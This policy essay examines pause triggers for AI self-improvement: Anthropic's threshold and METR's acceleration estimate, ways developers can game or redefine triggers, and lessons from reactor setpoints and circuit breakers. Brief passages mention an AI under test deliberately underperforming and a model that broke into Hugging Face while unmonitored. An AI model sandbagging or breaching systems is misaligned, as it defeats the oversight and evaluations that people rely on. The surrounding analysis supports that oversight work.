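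### Is AI the cause, and will the acceleration continue?

The policy sets a low bar. It doesn't require proof that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research, only that this be "plausible." METR's guess of about 80% easily meets that standard, and even a share below half, as Tadepalli estimates, could be substantial.

Before the detailed test, the same passage of the policy gives a stricter version, which describes an acceleration for reasons that "likely relate" to automation. A 30% chance that AI was a major cause would probably satisfy "plausible" but not "likely", while METR's guess would satisfy both.

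Whether AI must supply the whole doubling matters more. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, total progress has to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI's contribution alone would double it. If AI is responsible for half, total progress has to reach 3 times the old pace. The word "substantially" suggests that Anthropic did not intend to require AI to supply the whole doubling, but Anthropic's separate comparison with an AI-free rate has a similar effect.

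The doubling must also be one that "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". Cotra argues that better AI will speed up researchers more, which will produce better AI sooner, and that simply extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz likewise writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

But in Cotra's own model, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. If it grows only fast enough for that, Anthropic will keep making two years' progress every year without accelerating further, and the threshold will remain unmet. Readers have little evidence for judging which outcome is more likely, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Not wanting to help rivals go faster is a legitimate concern in a debate about slowing AI down, but the redactions prevent the public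 from checking the condition that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

### Who decides?

Anthropic considers the threshold met only "if we determine" that it is. Read literally, this means the threshold remains unmet until Anthropic agrees, even if Cotra and METR are right about all the facts. The policy sets no deadline for deciding once the evidence arrives.

Until February, the burden of proof was on Anthropic to show that each model was far enough from its thresholds. Anthropic could hardly have shown that in August, when it wrote in a confidential report that it was plausible that research had already more than doubled in speed. If the old burden of proof had applied to the new threshold, Anthropic would have had to act as if its July models had crossed it.

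There are reasons to leave the decision to Anthropic. Its staff have more evidence than anyone else, and even with METR's access the evidence supported several interpretations. Anthropic also made the dispute possible by publishing its threshold and letting critics see the confidential report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing much that it did not have to, some of it alarming. But Anthropic chose "not yet" and METR preferred "roughly two" for much the same figures, and only Anthropic's choice had any effect under the policy.

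### What a determination would change

The clearest consequence of determining that the threshold has been crossed would be an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. The determination would not by itself stop Anthropic's research. METR has already done part of such a review, covering the section on automated research. A formal review would have to cover every section, and Anthropic could withhold material from the reviewers only for legal reasons. Anthropic would also ask them to comment within thirty days, whereas METR published its review 83 days after news outlets reported on the August report.

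One of Anthropic's commitments to delay development could apply even before the company crosses the threshold. It covers cases where Anthropic has developed "or will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The S-1's wording comes close to the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because OpenAI's models have also been improving quickly. Anthropic could therefore acknowledge that it was about to cross the threshold and still have no duty to wait under this commitment.

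The immediate response to METR's findings came mostly from commentators. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence missing from the public version. Even without a subpoena, Anthropic's next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

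## How can a trigger be gamed or redefined?

Anthropic wrote its own threshold, measures its own progress and can reword the threshold with its board's approval. A developer in that position can avoid a pause without slowing its research by influencing the measurement or changing the threshold.

Influencing the measurement is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For instance, AI's share of a laboratory's code may track automation reasonably well while nothing depends on it. But if all training had to stop once that share reached 95%, the laboratory would have a reason to credit more of the code to people.

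### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. By their estimate, the extra duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. A halt in training would cost a frontier developer far more, so the incentive to stay below the trigger would be stronger.

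A developer can legally stay under a training limit of 10^26 operations by using 9.9 × 10^25, just as a firm can stop at 49 employees to avoid rules that apply at 50. But better algorithms would let the developer keep building more capable models without exceeding the limit.

Firms can count their employees exactly, and developers can plan a training run almost as precisely. But estimates of the progress multiplier are too imprecise for anyone to aim for 1.99, so under a rate-based trigger developers are more likely to dispute the estimate than to try to stay just below the threshold. Economists could detect the clustering in France because the country has so many firms. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could not tell clustering from chance.

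### Gaming each part of a trigger

Developers can stay below a trigger's threshold by dividing the work among several models. Suppose a law requires a pause when anyone trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer trains three models with 6 × 10^25 operations each, one to plan experiments, one to write code and one to analyse results, and connects them with software that passes work between them. The whole system took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train, but no single model exceeded the limit. The drafter could apply the limit to the whole system instead, but would then have to define where a system ends. Other quantities can be gamed in other ways. For example, a developer can make a model's perplexity worse without weakening the model.

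A company can change a threshold by reinterpreting its terms, even if the text stays the same. OpenAI has no published test for the "superhuman research-scientist agent" in its Critical threshold. If an agent began to outperform most of OpenAI's researchers, the company could decide that "superhuman" means outperforming the best of them, and later that it means outperforming a whole team. The duties of Anthropic's responsible scaling officer include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

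The baseline is easy to manipulate because one old score can affect both sides of the comparison. Suppose a developer's models scored 100 at the start of 2025, 110 at the end of that year and 130 at the end of 2026. The score rose by 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, a speedup of 2. The developer then retests only the middle model, using a better harness, and it scores 114. The gains become 14 and 16 points, and the speedup falls to about 1.1, although the newest model is as capable as before. A rule can prevent this by requiring the same harness for every model.

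Developers have the most opportunities to game a trigger through measurement, since they can keep their strongest models internal and unreported. Anthropic's risk reports can be six months apart, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff started using the day after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic has promised a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but that period starts only when the company makes the determination.

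A company can also choose when to announce a result. OpenAI's halt rule applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so if it does that before announcing a Critical rating, it never has to halt. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, it declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run that it had paused. The framework tells staff to begin work on safeguards before any formal determination, and OpenAI had already paused some development, so this order of events is not evidence of bad faith. But it does show that the halt rule might add little.

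Some gaps in measurement are unintentional. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An AI system under test may also distort its results, for example by deliberately performing below its ability.

A developer can weaken the last part of a trigger, the consequence, without changing the threshold. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it required for models above a certain level of ability, so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting unguarded access, and that the few employees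 able to steal a model added little to that danger.

### Honest revision

That explanation may well be right, because companies write these rules years before they need them, and some turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company decided that those abilities did not justify the safeguards, so it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that prompts more testing, which avoided false alarms.

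Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can check whether it gave notice, explained the change, let anyone independent review it, and made it while a model was close to the line. They can also ask whether the change made the rule looser or stricter. Two revisions from 2026 give mixed answers:

| | Anthropic's July rewording | OpenAI's planned rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Policy allows publication on the day a change takes effect | Foreseen in April 2025, announced in August 2026 |
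| Reasons | Specific: AI might only be offsetting a slowdown | General: the company needs a broader approach |
| Review | Board approval, after consulting an independent trust | Plans to involve outside organisations |
| Distance from the line | Five weeks before a report whose confidential estimate was just below 2 | Eleven days after OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability |
| Direction | Harder to cross | Unknown, though monitoring is already stricter |

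OpenAI reported the August finding about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The timing is less suspicious because the company had earlier planned to update the framework before any model became Critical. But that also means it had sixteen months to make the update.

The timing of a redefinition is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks, because people often discover that a definition is vague only when they have to apply it. A better test is whether the company reports its results under both the old and new wording. Anthropic came close to this in August, when it said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The older wording used that comparison, so by the company's own estimate the July change had not affected whether the trigger was met. The change will matter if AI more than doubles the speed of research while total progress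 stays below twice its historical best.

Advance notice of policy changes is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and Anthropic's commitment to it has become slightly weaker. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 version, quotes a promise to publish changes "before" they took effect. The current policy allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date. Neither wording gives outsiders time to object. Delaying any loosening by ninety days, while letting stricter wording take effect at once, would make it much harder to weaken a threshold as a model approached it.

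A milder consequence can make a company more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit a crossing, because that would bring very costly safeguards or a pause. They were unhappy that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, but concluded that honesty about its constraints was better than a promise it would not keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, includes the opposing view that a company has shown self-governance doesn't work if it can't trust itself to measure a threshold when crossing it would hurt the company. Both points seem right, and together they are a strong argument against letting anyone who would lose from a pause do the measuring.

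### Competitor clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI both have clauses that make their commitments depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version extended this to cases where any rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

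Besides promising to delay when it is clearly ahead, Anthropic has made two commitments of this kind. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay development until it can. If a single competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. As thezvi points out, these commitments don't cover the most likely case, a close competitor with weaker safety.

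OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause covers rivals that "develop or release" such a system, so an unreleased model could be enough, although OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as applying when a rival "releases" one.

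The clauses work very differently when a company knows little about its rivals, as is usual. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival's are weaker. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information, in which case it doesn't have to delay.

The main argument for clauses that make a pause depend on what rivals do comes from Anthropic, which argues against pausing alone because a careful developer that fell behind could lose its ability to do safety research. A conditional promise is also easier to keep, and it could encourage rivals to improve if they know that others will match them.

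However, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's clause requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but it could still weaken them most of the way to the rival's level. Williams and Freund also warn that an escape clause rewards a company for arguing that it adds little to the risk. Several companies could make that argument at once, each treating the others' models as part of the background risk.

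The clause is especially dangerous for a trigger based on self-improvement, because it would release developers when several of them were accelerating together, which is when a pause would matter most. A clause that required a developer to notify a regulator and wait for a decision would keep some of the protection without forcing one company to stop alone indefinitely.

### What the remedies can and cannot fix

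Outside evaluators can stop a developer from choosing the most favorable figure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company, under protocols for conflicts of interest and disputes. Their assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not the pace of research. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 its independent trust has been able to request a review whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. But evaluators depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish, as the redactions in METR's report showed. They also can't fix a vague definition, because two honest assessors may disagree about what "superhuman" means.

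Using several indicators together, as Chan and colleagues recommend, also makes gaming harder. Suppose a developer can hide a real acceleration from any one indicator half the time. If a pause starts when at least two of four indicators detect the acceleration, the developer avoids a pause only 31% of the time, provided that each attempt to hide it succeeds or fails independently. In practice, the attempts may not be independent, because concealing one powerful internal model could distort benchmark scores, surveys and spending figures together. If the method for combining the indicators isn't fixed in advance, the developer can also point to whichever one looks best.

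Unannounced inspections prevent a developer from preparing for them. If a developer hid a model for three months of the year, there would be a 68% chance that at least one of four inspections on random days fell in those months. Continuous records would be better. OpenAI already monitors its most capable models throughout training that involves tools, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power that those models use to run. The monitoring was built to catch misconduct, but similar records could show how much research AI was doing. Surprise inspections do not help with estimating a rate, which still takes months of readings, and they cannot cover computers that inspectors don't know about.

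Staff may know about other violations. Anthropic lets employees report violations anonymously and to more than one person, including a board member if the complaint concerns the responsible scaling officer. It promises to protect them from retaliation and says non-disparagement agreements will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. But employees can report only what they know about. In July, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, Anthropic stopped giving the fully unredacted risk report to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees access to at least 200 people.

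Protection for employees who report violations also works best when the rule is clear. Anthropic alone decides whether it has crossed its threshold, so an employee who believed research had doubled in speed could report a disagreement, but not necessarily a violation.

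## How do reactors and stock exchanges set automatic stops?

Anthropic's threshold counts as crossed only when the company decides it has been. By contrast, nuclear reactors shut down and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when a reading reaches a number fixed in advance, and people investigate afterwards.

### From the safety limit to the setpoint

US regulations, in the eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, start with a safety limit on a quantity such as pressure, chosen to protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds the limit, the operator must shut it down, review the cause and wait for permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before restarting. The automatic stop must act before the reactor exceeds the limit.

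Engineers find the right point in two steps. They first simulate accidents to find the reading at which protective action must begin, called the analytical limit. According to ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a guide from a professional society for measurement and control, the simulations account for the reactor's behavior and the instruments' response time. The gap between the safety limit and the analytical limit therefore allows for how much the reading changes before the stop takes effect. If pressure rises by 20 units a second and the stop takes two seconds to work, the gap has to be at least 40 units.

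The simulations normally leave out instrument error, so the second step subtracts an allowance for it:

> highest safe setpoint = safety limit − travel before the stop works − measurement error

This is a simplification, because the safety limit and the reading are often different quantities.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), explains how large the error allowance should be and endorses the standard ISA 67.04.01. For each random source of error, engineers need a range that they are 95% confident contains at least 95% of the errors. If they have too little data for that, they must choose an outer bound and document their reasons. Plants may use another method if they can justify it.

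Engineers then have to combine the errors. *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011) describes the usual practice. Independent random errors partly cancel out, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root. Errors of 3 and 4 give a total of 5. If the two errors have a common cause, engineers add them in full, which gives 7.

The right method is not always obvious. The NRC gives the example of an instrument that may drift by 0.25% every six months and is recalibrated every 24 months. The allowance should be 1% if the drift always goes the same way, but 0.5% is enough if each six-month drift is independent of the last.

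Plants learned from their mistakes to leave these margins. The industry began work on the standard in the mid-1970s, after operators had reported many setpoints outside their permitted range. ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018) lists too small a margin as the most common reason. Some plants had put the setpoint exactly at the limit, so any drift in the wrong direction took it past the limit.

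### A trip at 109% power

Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) gives a Virginia plant's figures for the trip, or automatic shutdown, that acts when the reactor's power is too high.

| Point on the scale | Share of full power |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 100% |
| Top of the normal range | 102% |
| Actual setpoint | 109% |
| Highest setpoint that allows for error | 111.7% |
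| Analytical limit | 118% |

The error allowance is 6.3 points. The largest single error, about 5 points, comes from plant conditions that distort the reading, not from the electronics. Dominion combined all nine errors by the square-root method. Adding them up would have given an allowance of about 13 points and a highest allowable setpoint of about 105%, close enough to normal operation to risk frequent false trips. Dominion set the trip 2.7 points lower than it had to, which still leaves 7 points between the normal range and a shutdown.

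Technicians also check the trip by feeding in a test signal and noting the reading at which the channel (one sensor and its electronics) responds. If a channel at North Anna responds only above 110%, staff must treat it as out of order, even though 110% is within the error allowance. This lets them catch a drifting instrument before it becomes dangerous.

### Level and rate

*Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) lists the trips, or automatic shutdowns, in a typical Westinghouse reactor. A level trip acts when power is too high, and a rate trip acts when power rises too fast. The reactor has both because each can miss an accident that the other catches. If power jumped from 40% to 55% of full power within a second, it would still be far below the level trip's 109% setpoint, but the rate trip would act. If power rose by one percentage point a minute, the rate trip would never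 act, and the level trip would stop the reactor at 109%.

Operators also use a lower trip level when they expect less power. North Anna has a second power trip set at 25%, for use when the reactor is running at about 10%, so that a surge starting at low power trips the reactor sooner.

North Anna's safety analysis relies on the level trips and not on the rate trip, for which Dominion had not calculated an error allowance. Reactor instruments can measure a rate within seconds, whereas analysts need months to measure the rate of AI progress. The precedent counts against relying on a rate-based trigger alone, but it doesn't rule one out, because the speed of AI progress is itself part of the danger.

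### Two channels out of four

For most of these trips, four channels measure the same quantity and the reactor shuts down when any two of them pass the setpoint. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real danger, independently of the others:

| Channels that must agree | Chance of a false trip | Chance of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
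| Any one of four | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Any two of four | 0.06% | 4 in a million |
| All four | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |

The two-of-four rule reduces both kinds of error, which moving the setpoint cannot do.

NRC's *RTS Instrumentation* (2004) explains that some water-level trips need four channels instead of three because their sensors also help to control the plant. A faulty sensor could cause the water to run low, and a second fault could hide the problem. One trip acts only if all four of the turbine's stop valves close, which is acceptable because other trips protect the reactor core. Trips that monitor the electricity supply to the coolant pumps include a short delay so that a momentary dip doesn't shut down the plant.

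The figures in the table are correct only if the channels fail independently, and real channels often don't. Eide and colleagues estimated that the whole Westinghouse system would fail to shut down the reactor about 2.2 times in 100,000 attempts if no operator stepped in. About 95% of that risk came from a single cause disabling several parts at once. In 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the coils that should have opened the circuit breakers failed. A second mechanism could have opened the breakers, but only when an operator pressed a switch, so the industry made that mechanism automatic.

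The breakers also stop the reactor by default. The protection system powers an electrical coil that holds each breaker closed. If the coil loses power, the breaker opens and the control rods drop into the core.

### Market-wide halts

Stock exchanges adopted automatic halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential commission recommended "circuit breakers" to give traders time to find buyers, check their positions and arrange credit.

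The first version of the stock exchanges' automatic stop, in 1988, halted trading for an hour when the Dow fell 250 points. That was about 12% of the index at the time, but share prices rose so much that by early 1997 it was less than 4%. Exchanges raised the point limits, then switched to percentages in 1998, after a fall of about 7% had closed the market early. A fixed limit on training computation also drifts, but it becomes looser over time, whereas the points limit became stricter.

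The present rule, which the New York Stock Exchange publishes as Rule 7.12, compares the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Because the baseline moves every day, the market could fall 6% a day for five days, losing 27% in total, without a halt.

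The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed after fifteen minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13% line, though it closed 12% down on the 16th. Exchanges and trading firms later reviewed the halts and concluded that they had worked as intended. Prices kept falling until 23 March, but the halts were designed to keep trading orderly, not to stop a decline.

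### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's stock market circuit breaker took effect at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds, the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

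Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as the price nears a threshold because they fear being unable to sell once trading stops, and their selling pushes the price closer to it. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart.

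*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2024) models this. In the model, some investors borrow to buy shares and depend on being able to adjust their holdings quickly. As a halt becomes more likely, they sell, which makes prices more volatile and a halt even more likely. This shows that rational investors could produce a magnet effect, but not how large the effect is in practice.

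Measurements of the magnet effect are less clear. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied individual shares in Taiwan, where the exchange capped daily price movements. Prices sped up markedly as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence was weak for the lower limit, which is the one that resembles a crash. In China, bad economic news and a falling currency also gave people reasons to sell. The CSI 300 fell about another 5% on 11 January, after the regulator had suspended the breaker. The rule probably made the first week worse, but two days of trading are too few to tell by how much.

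### What an AI trigger could borrow

Drafters can use the reactor method to justify a setpoint, with separate allowances for error and for delay. The error allowance depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose two estimates of AI progress could each be wrong by 0.3. If the errors are independent, the combined allowance is 0.42. If both estimates rely on the same benchmark scores, the errors have a common cause, and the allowance should be 0.6.

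For the same reason, four indicators that all use the developer's data are closer to one independent channel than to four. An outside benchmark, electricity records and staff interviews would be less likely to fail together, even if each were less accurate.

An AI regulator could also test its stop, as American exchanges do in industry-wide exercises. It could give its analysts invented data containing a hidden acceleration, and see whether they notice it and how long the developer takes to halt a training run. OpenAI's partial pause in August was voluntary, so it did not show how quickly a developer would obey an outside order.

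Automatic consequences would be harder to copy, because someone has to interpret the evidence of an acceleration. A regulator could at least copy the breaker's default, so that missing data leads to a stop. For example, permission to train large models could lapse every few months unless the developer supplied the required measurements.

### Where the analogies fail

Reactor engineers can calculate how much heat and pressure the barriers will withstand. Nobody can calculate a comparable limit for AI progress, and even the point at which that progress becomes self-sustaining is not a point at which harm begins. The setpoint formula therefore lacks its first term for AI.

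Stock exchanges don't have a physical limit either. No theory shows that a 7% fall is dangerous and a 6% fall is safe, but the rule is workable because a false alarm stops trading for only fifteen minutes. A ninety-day pause in AI development would be far more disruptive, so developers would have much more reason to dispute an arbitrary line. This is a reason to make the first consequence of an AI trigger short or mild.

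AI also lacks a calibrated instrument. A technician can feed a known signal into a reactor channel, and an exchange can calculate its index exactly from recorded trades. No laboratory has a known progress multiplier that analysts could use to check their methods. Analysts can test their arithmetic on invented data, but that can't show whether benchmark scores reflect real progress.

Reactor engineers and stock exchanges also learned from failures. Eide and colleagues drew on about 15,000 reports from working reactors, and exchanges had the crash of 1987. Even so, experts once underestimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed, because they assumed its redundant parts would fail independently. AI developers have records of models misbehaving, but nobody has a record of an intelligence explosion or of a trigger that failed to stop one.

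### Could a known threshold cause a rush?

Traders, unlike reactors, change their behavior when they know an automatic stop exists, and AI developers would too. If a pause would freeze everyone's position, each developer would want to be ahead when it began.

Suppose five equal developers face a rule that pauses all of them when their average pace reaches twice the baseline, and the average is now 1.4 times the baseline. If one developer speeds up by half, the average rises only to 1.54. That developer gets the whole benefit of speeding up and brings the pause only slightly closer. If all five do the same, the average reaches 2.1 and the pause begins. Without the rule, the industry might have stayed at 1.4.

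A rule that measured and paused each developer separately would create the opposite incentive. A developer near the threshold would gain by slowing down or hiding its progress, much as some French firms stay at 49 employees to avoid rules that apply at 50.

Developers can't react as fast as traders, because chips take time to install and large training runs last for months. But they could quickly move chips from serving customers to research, or cut short their safety tests. Cutting tests short would be especially harmful, because the newest models would be the least tested just as the pause began. No one has observed such a rush in AI, so any estimate of its size is a guess.

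Developers could not race towards a secret threshold, but they would also lose the common knowledge that makes it easier for rivals to stop together. The rule's drafter has more control over what happens to training runs already in progress. If the rule let developers finish them, each developer would have a reason to start as many as possible before the pause.

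## How early must the trigger fire?

Engineers set a reactor to shut down before a reading reaches its safety limit because the reading keeps climbing until the shutdown takes effect, which takes seconds. Pausing AI would take much longer. Data have to accumulate for months before anyone can tell that progress has sped up, and then people have to analyse the data, reach a decision and halt the work. If progress keeps accelerating during that time, the trigger has to fire well before the danger point.

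### Sixteen months at Anthropic

Events at Anthropic give a rough length for each stage of the delay. METR dates the company's acceleration from about October 2025.

| Stage | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Data accumulate | Progress sped up around October 2025, and Anthropic compared the old and new slopes of its index in April 2026 | 6 months |
| Someone analyses them | METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 | 7 months |
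| A body decides | Anthropic had announced no decision by early December | At least 1 month |
| Work slows | Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown on 12 September, and the company announced limits on its own research on 30 November | 11 weeks |

The first two stages took thirteen months, and ten months in, Anthropic still denied a doubling in its August report. At twice the old pace, thirteen months brings about as much progress as two years did before. The last stage overlapped with the others, but if the stages had run one after another, the delay would have been more than sixteen months.

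Some of this delay was avoidable. According to Bot Mutiny's dates, METR began work inside Anthropic on 12 August, four months after the company's own comparison, and needed only twelve weeks to investigate and publish. Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were slow too. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, and its view that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold appeared 113 days after that date. But an earlier investigation would have had less evidence. In April, Anthropic's estimate of the speedup still more than doubled if one assumed the new trend began one model later.

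The lag may also be shorter than thirteen months. In his September essay (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, dated the drastic speedup to "roughly this summer", which would put METR's findings only four or five months behind it. In May, the writer Benjamin Todd was still asking in the title of a post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* All three dates could be right if the pace rose gradually, leaving its old trend in October and reaching double only months later. METR's figure would not show such a rise because it is an average over the whole period. If the rise was gradual, people took thirteen months to establish that progress had sped up at all, but perhaps only four to establish that it had roughly doubled.

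### Choosing the number

Suppose a government wants AI development to halt before the progress multiplier reaches 8. Reactor engineers subtract their allowances from the limit. A multiplier grows by ratios, so here the government has to divide:

> highest safe threshold = limit ÷ growth during the delay ÷ measurement error

If the multiplier doubles every six months and the whole delay is a year, the multiplier rises fourfold before the pause takes effect. The threshold can therefore be no higher than 2. If the true multiplier might be 1.5 times the measured one, the threshold must drop to about 1.3. An error of that size is realistic, since the top of METR's interval for Anthropic, 2.8, is about 1.5 times its central estimate of 1.9.

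The result depends heavily on the length of the delay and the speed of the acceleration:

| Whole delay | Threshold if the multiplier doubles every 6 months | Threshold if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 18 months | None | 1.9 |

With an eighteen-month delay and the faster acceleration, the formula gives 0.7, so the alarm would have to go off before progress had sped up at all. Anthropic's sixteen months is uncomfortably close to that delay. Even when the rule works as intended, developers would make about 4.3 years of progress at the old pace before the halt, in the year it takes the multiplier to climb from 2 to 8.

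A threshold of 1.3 is hard to use with present measurements. Suppose a laboratory's pace settles at a harmless 1.2 times the baseline, and an evaluator measures it with METR's margin of error. About one reading in four would be above 1.3, while fewer than one in a thousand would be above 2. METR's estimate with all developers included was 1.4, so a trigger set at 1.3 might already have fired for the whole industry. An evaluator also can't tell from one reading whether a laboratory will stay at 1.2 or is on its way to 8.

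The regulator could insist on firmer evidence, but smaller changes take longer to confirm. In the earlier example of an index read every two months, analysts needed ten months to tell a doubled pace from the old one. By the same test, they would need 22 months to confirm a steady pace of 1.33 times the old one. Lowering the threshold to allow for delay can therefore lengthen the delay, unless the regulator accepts more false alarms.

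People can also misread the cause of an early alarm. Todd noted that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He attributed this acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. Such a shift can raise the growth rate of the total even if neither company is growing faster than before.

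Anthropic's own acceleration is a more awkward case. According to Lorica's summary of METR's view, factors other than AI's help probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. A threshold of 1.3 might have stopped work that winter over a speedup that AI had not mainly caused. METR now thinks AI accounts for most of the speedup, so the trigger could have been wrong when it fired and still have given a useful warning of what followed.

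### How fast might the multiplier grow?

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year of November 2026 is the best-known argument that little time is left for delay. It assumes that METR is right that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, that AI is the main cause, and that the feedback loop compounds. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. It depends most on the compounding, because if the pace only stayed doubled, that year would bring just two years of ordinary progress.

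The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The main model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings, gives a median date of February 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's published figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extrapolating the labour speedup reported by staff gives mid-2028. Even a straight-line projection of the recent pace reaches the milestone by the end of 2027.

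These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement means less than it seems to. The forecasters were also badly surprised by METR's findings, which they took to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They concluded that their model had underestimated the speed of progress, though METR's estimate may also be too high.

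One version of their forecast assumes that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. At that rate the multiplier doubles about once a year, so a twelve-month delay would allow a threshold of 2.7 instead of 1.3. But two uncertain points are a poor basis for choosing a threshold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

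Ord points out that the feedback loop has a minimum generation time, which is a theoretical reason to expect slower growth. Once the loop reached that minimum, the multiplier would stop doubling every six months, though progress could already be very fast. If the multiplier levelled off at 2, delaying the pause by a year would still allow two years' worth of ordinary progress, but the multiplier would be no higher at the end of the year, and the early threshold would have been unnecessary.

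### Waiting without an alarm

Delay matters less if the rule doesn't depend on detecting an acceleration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

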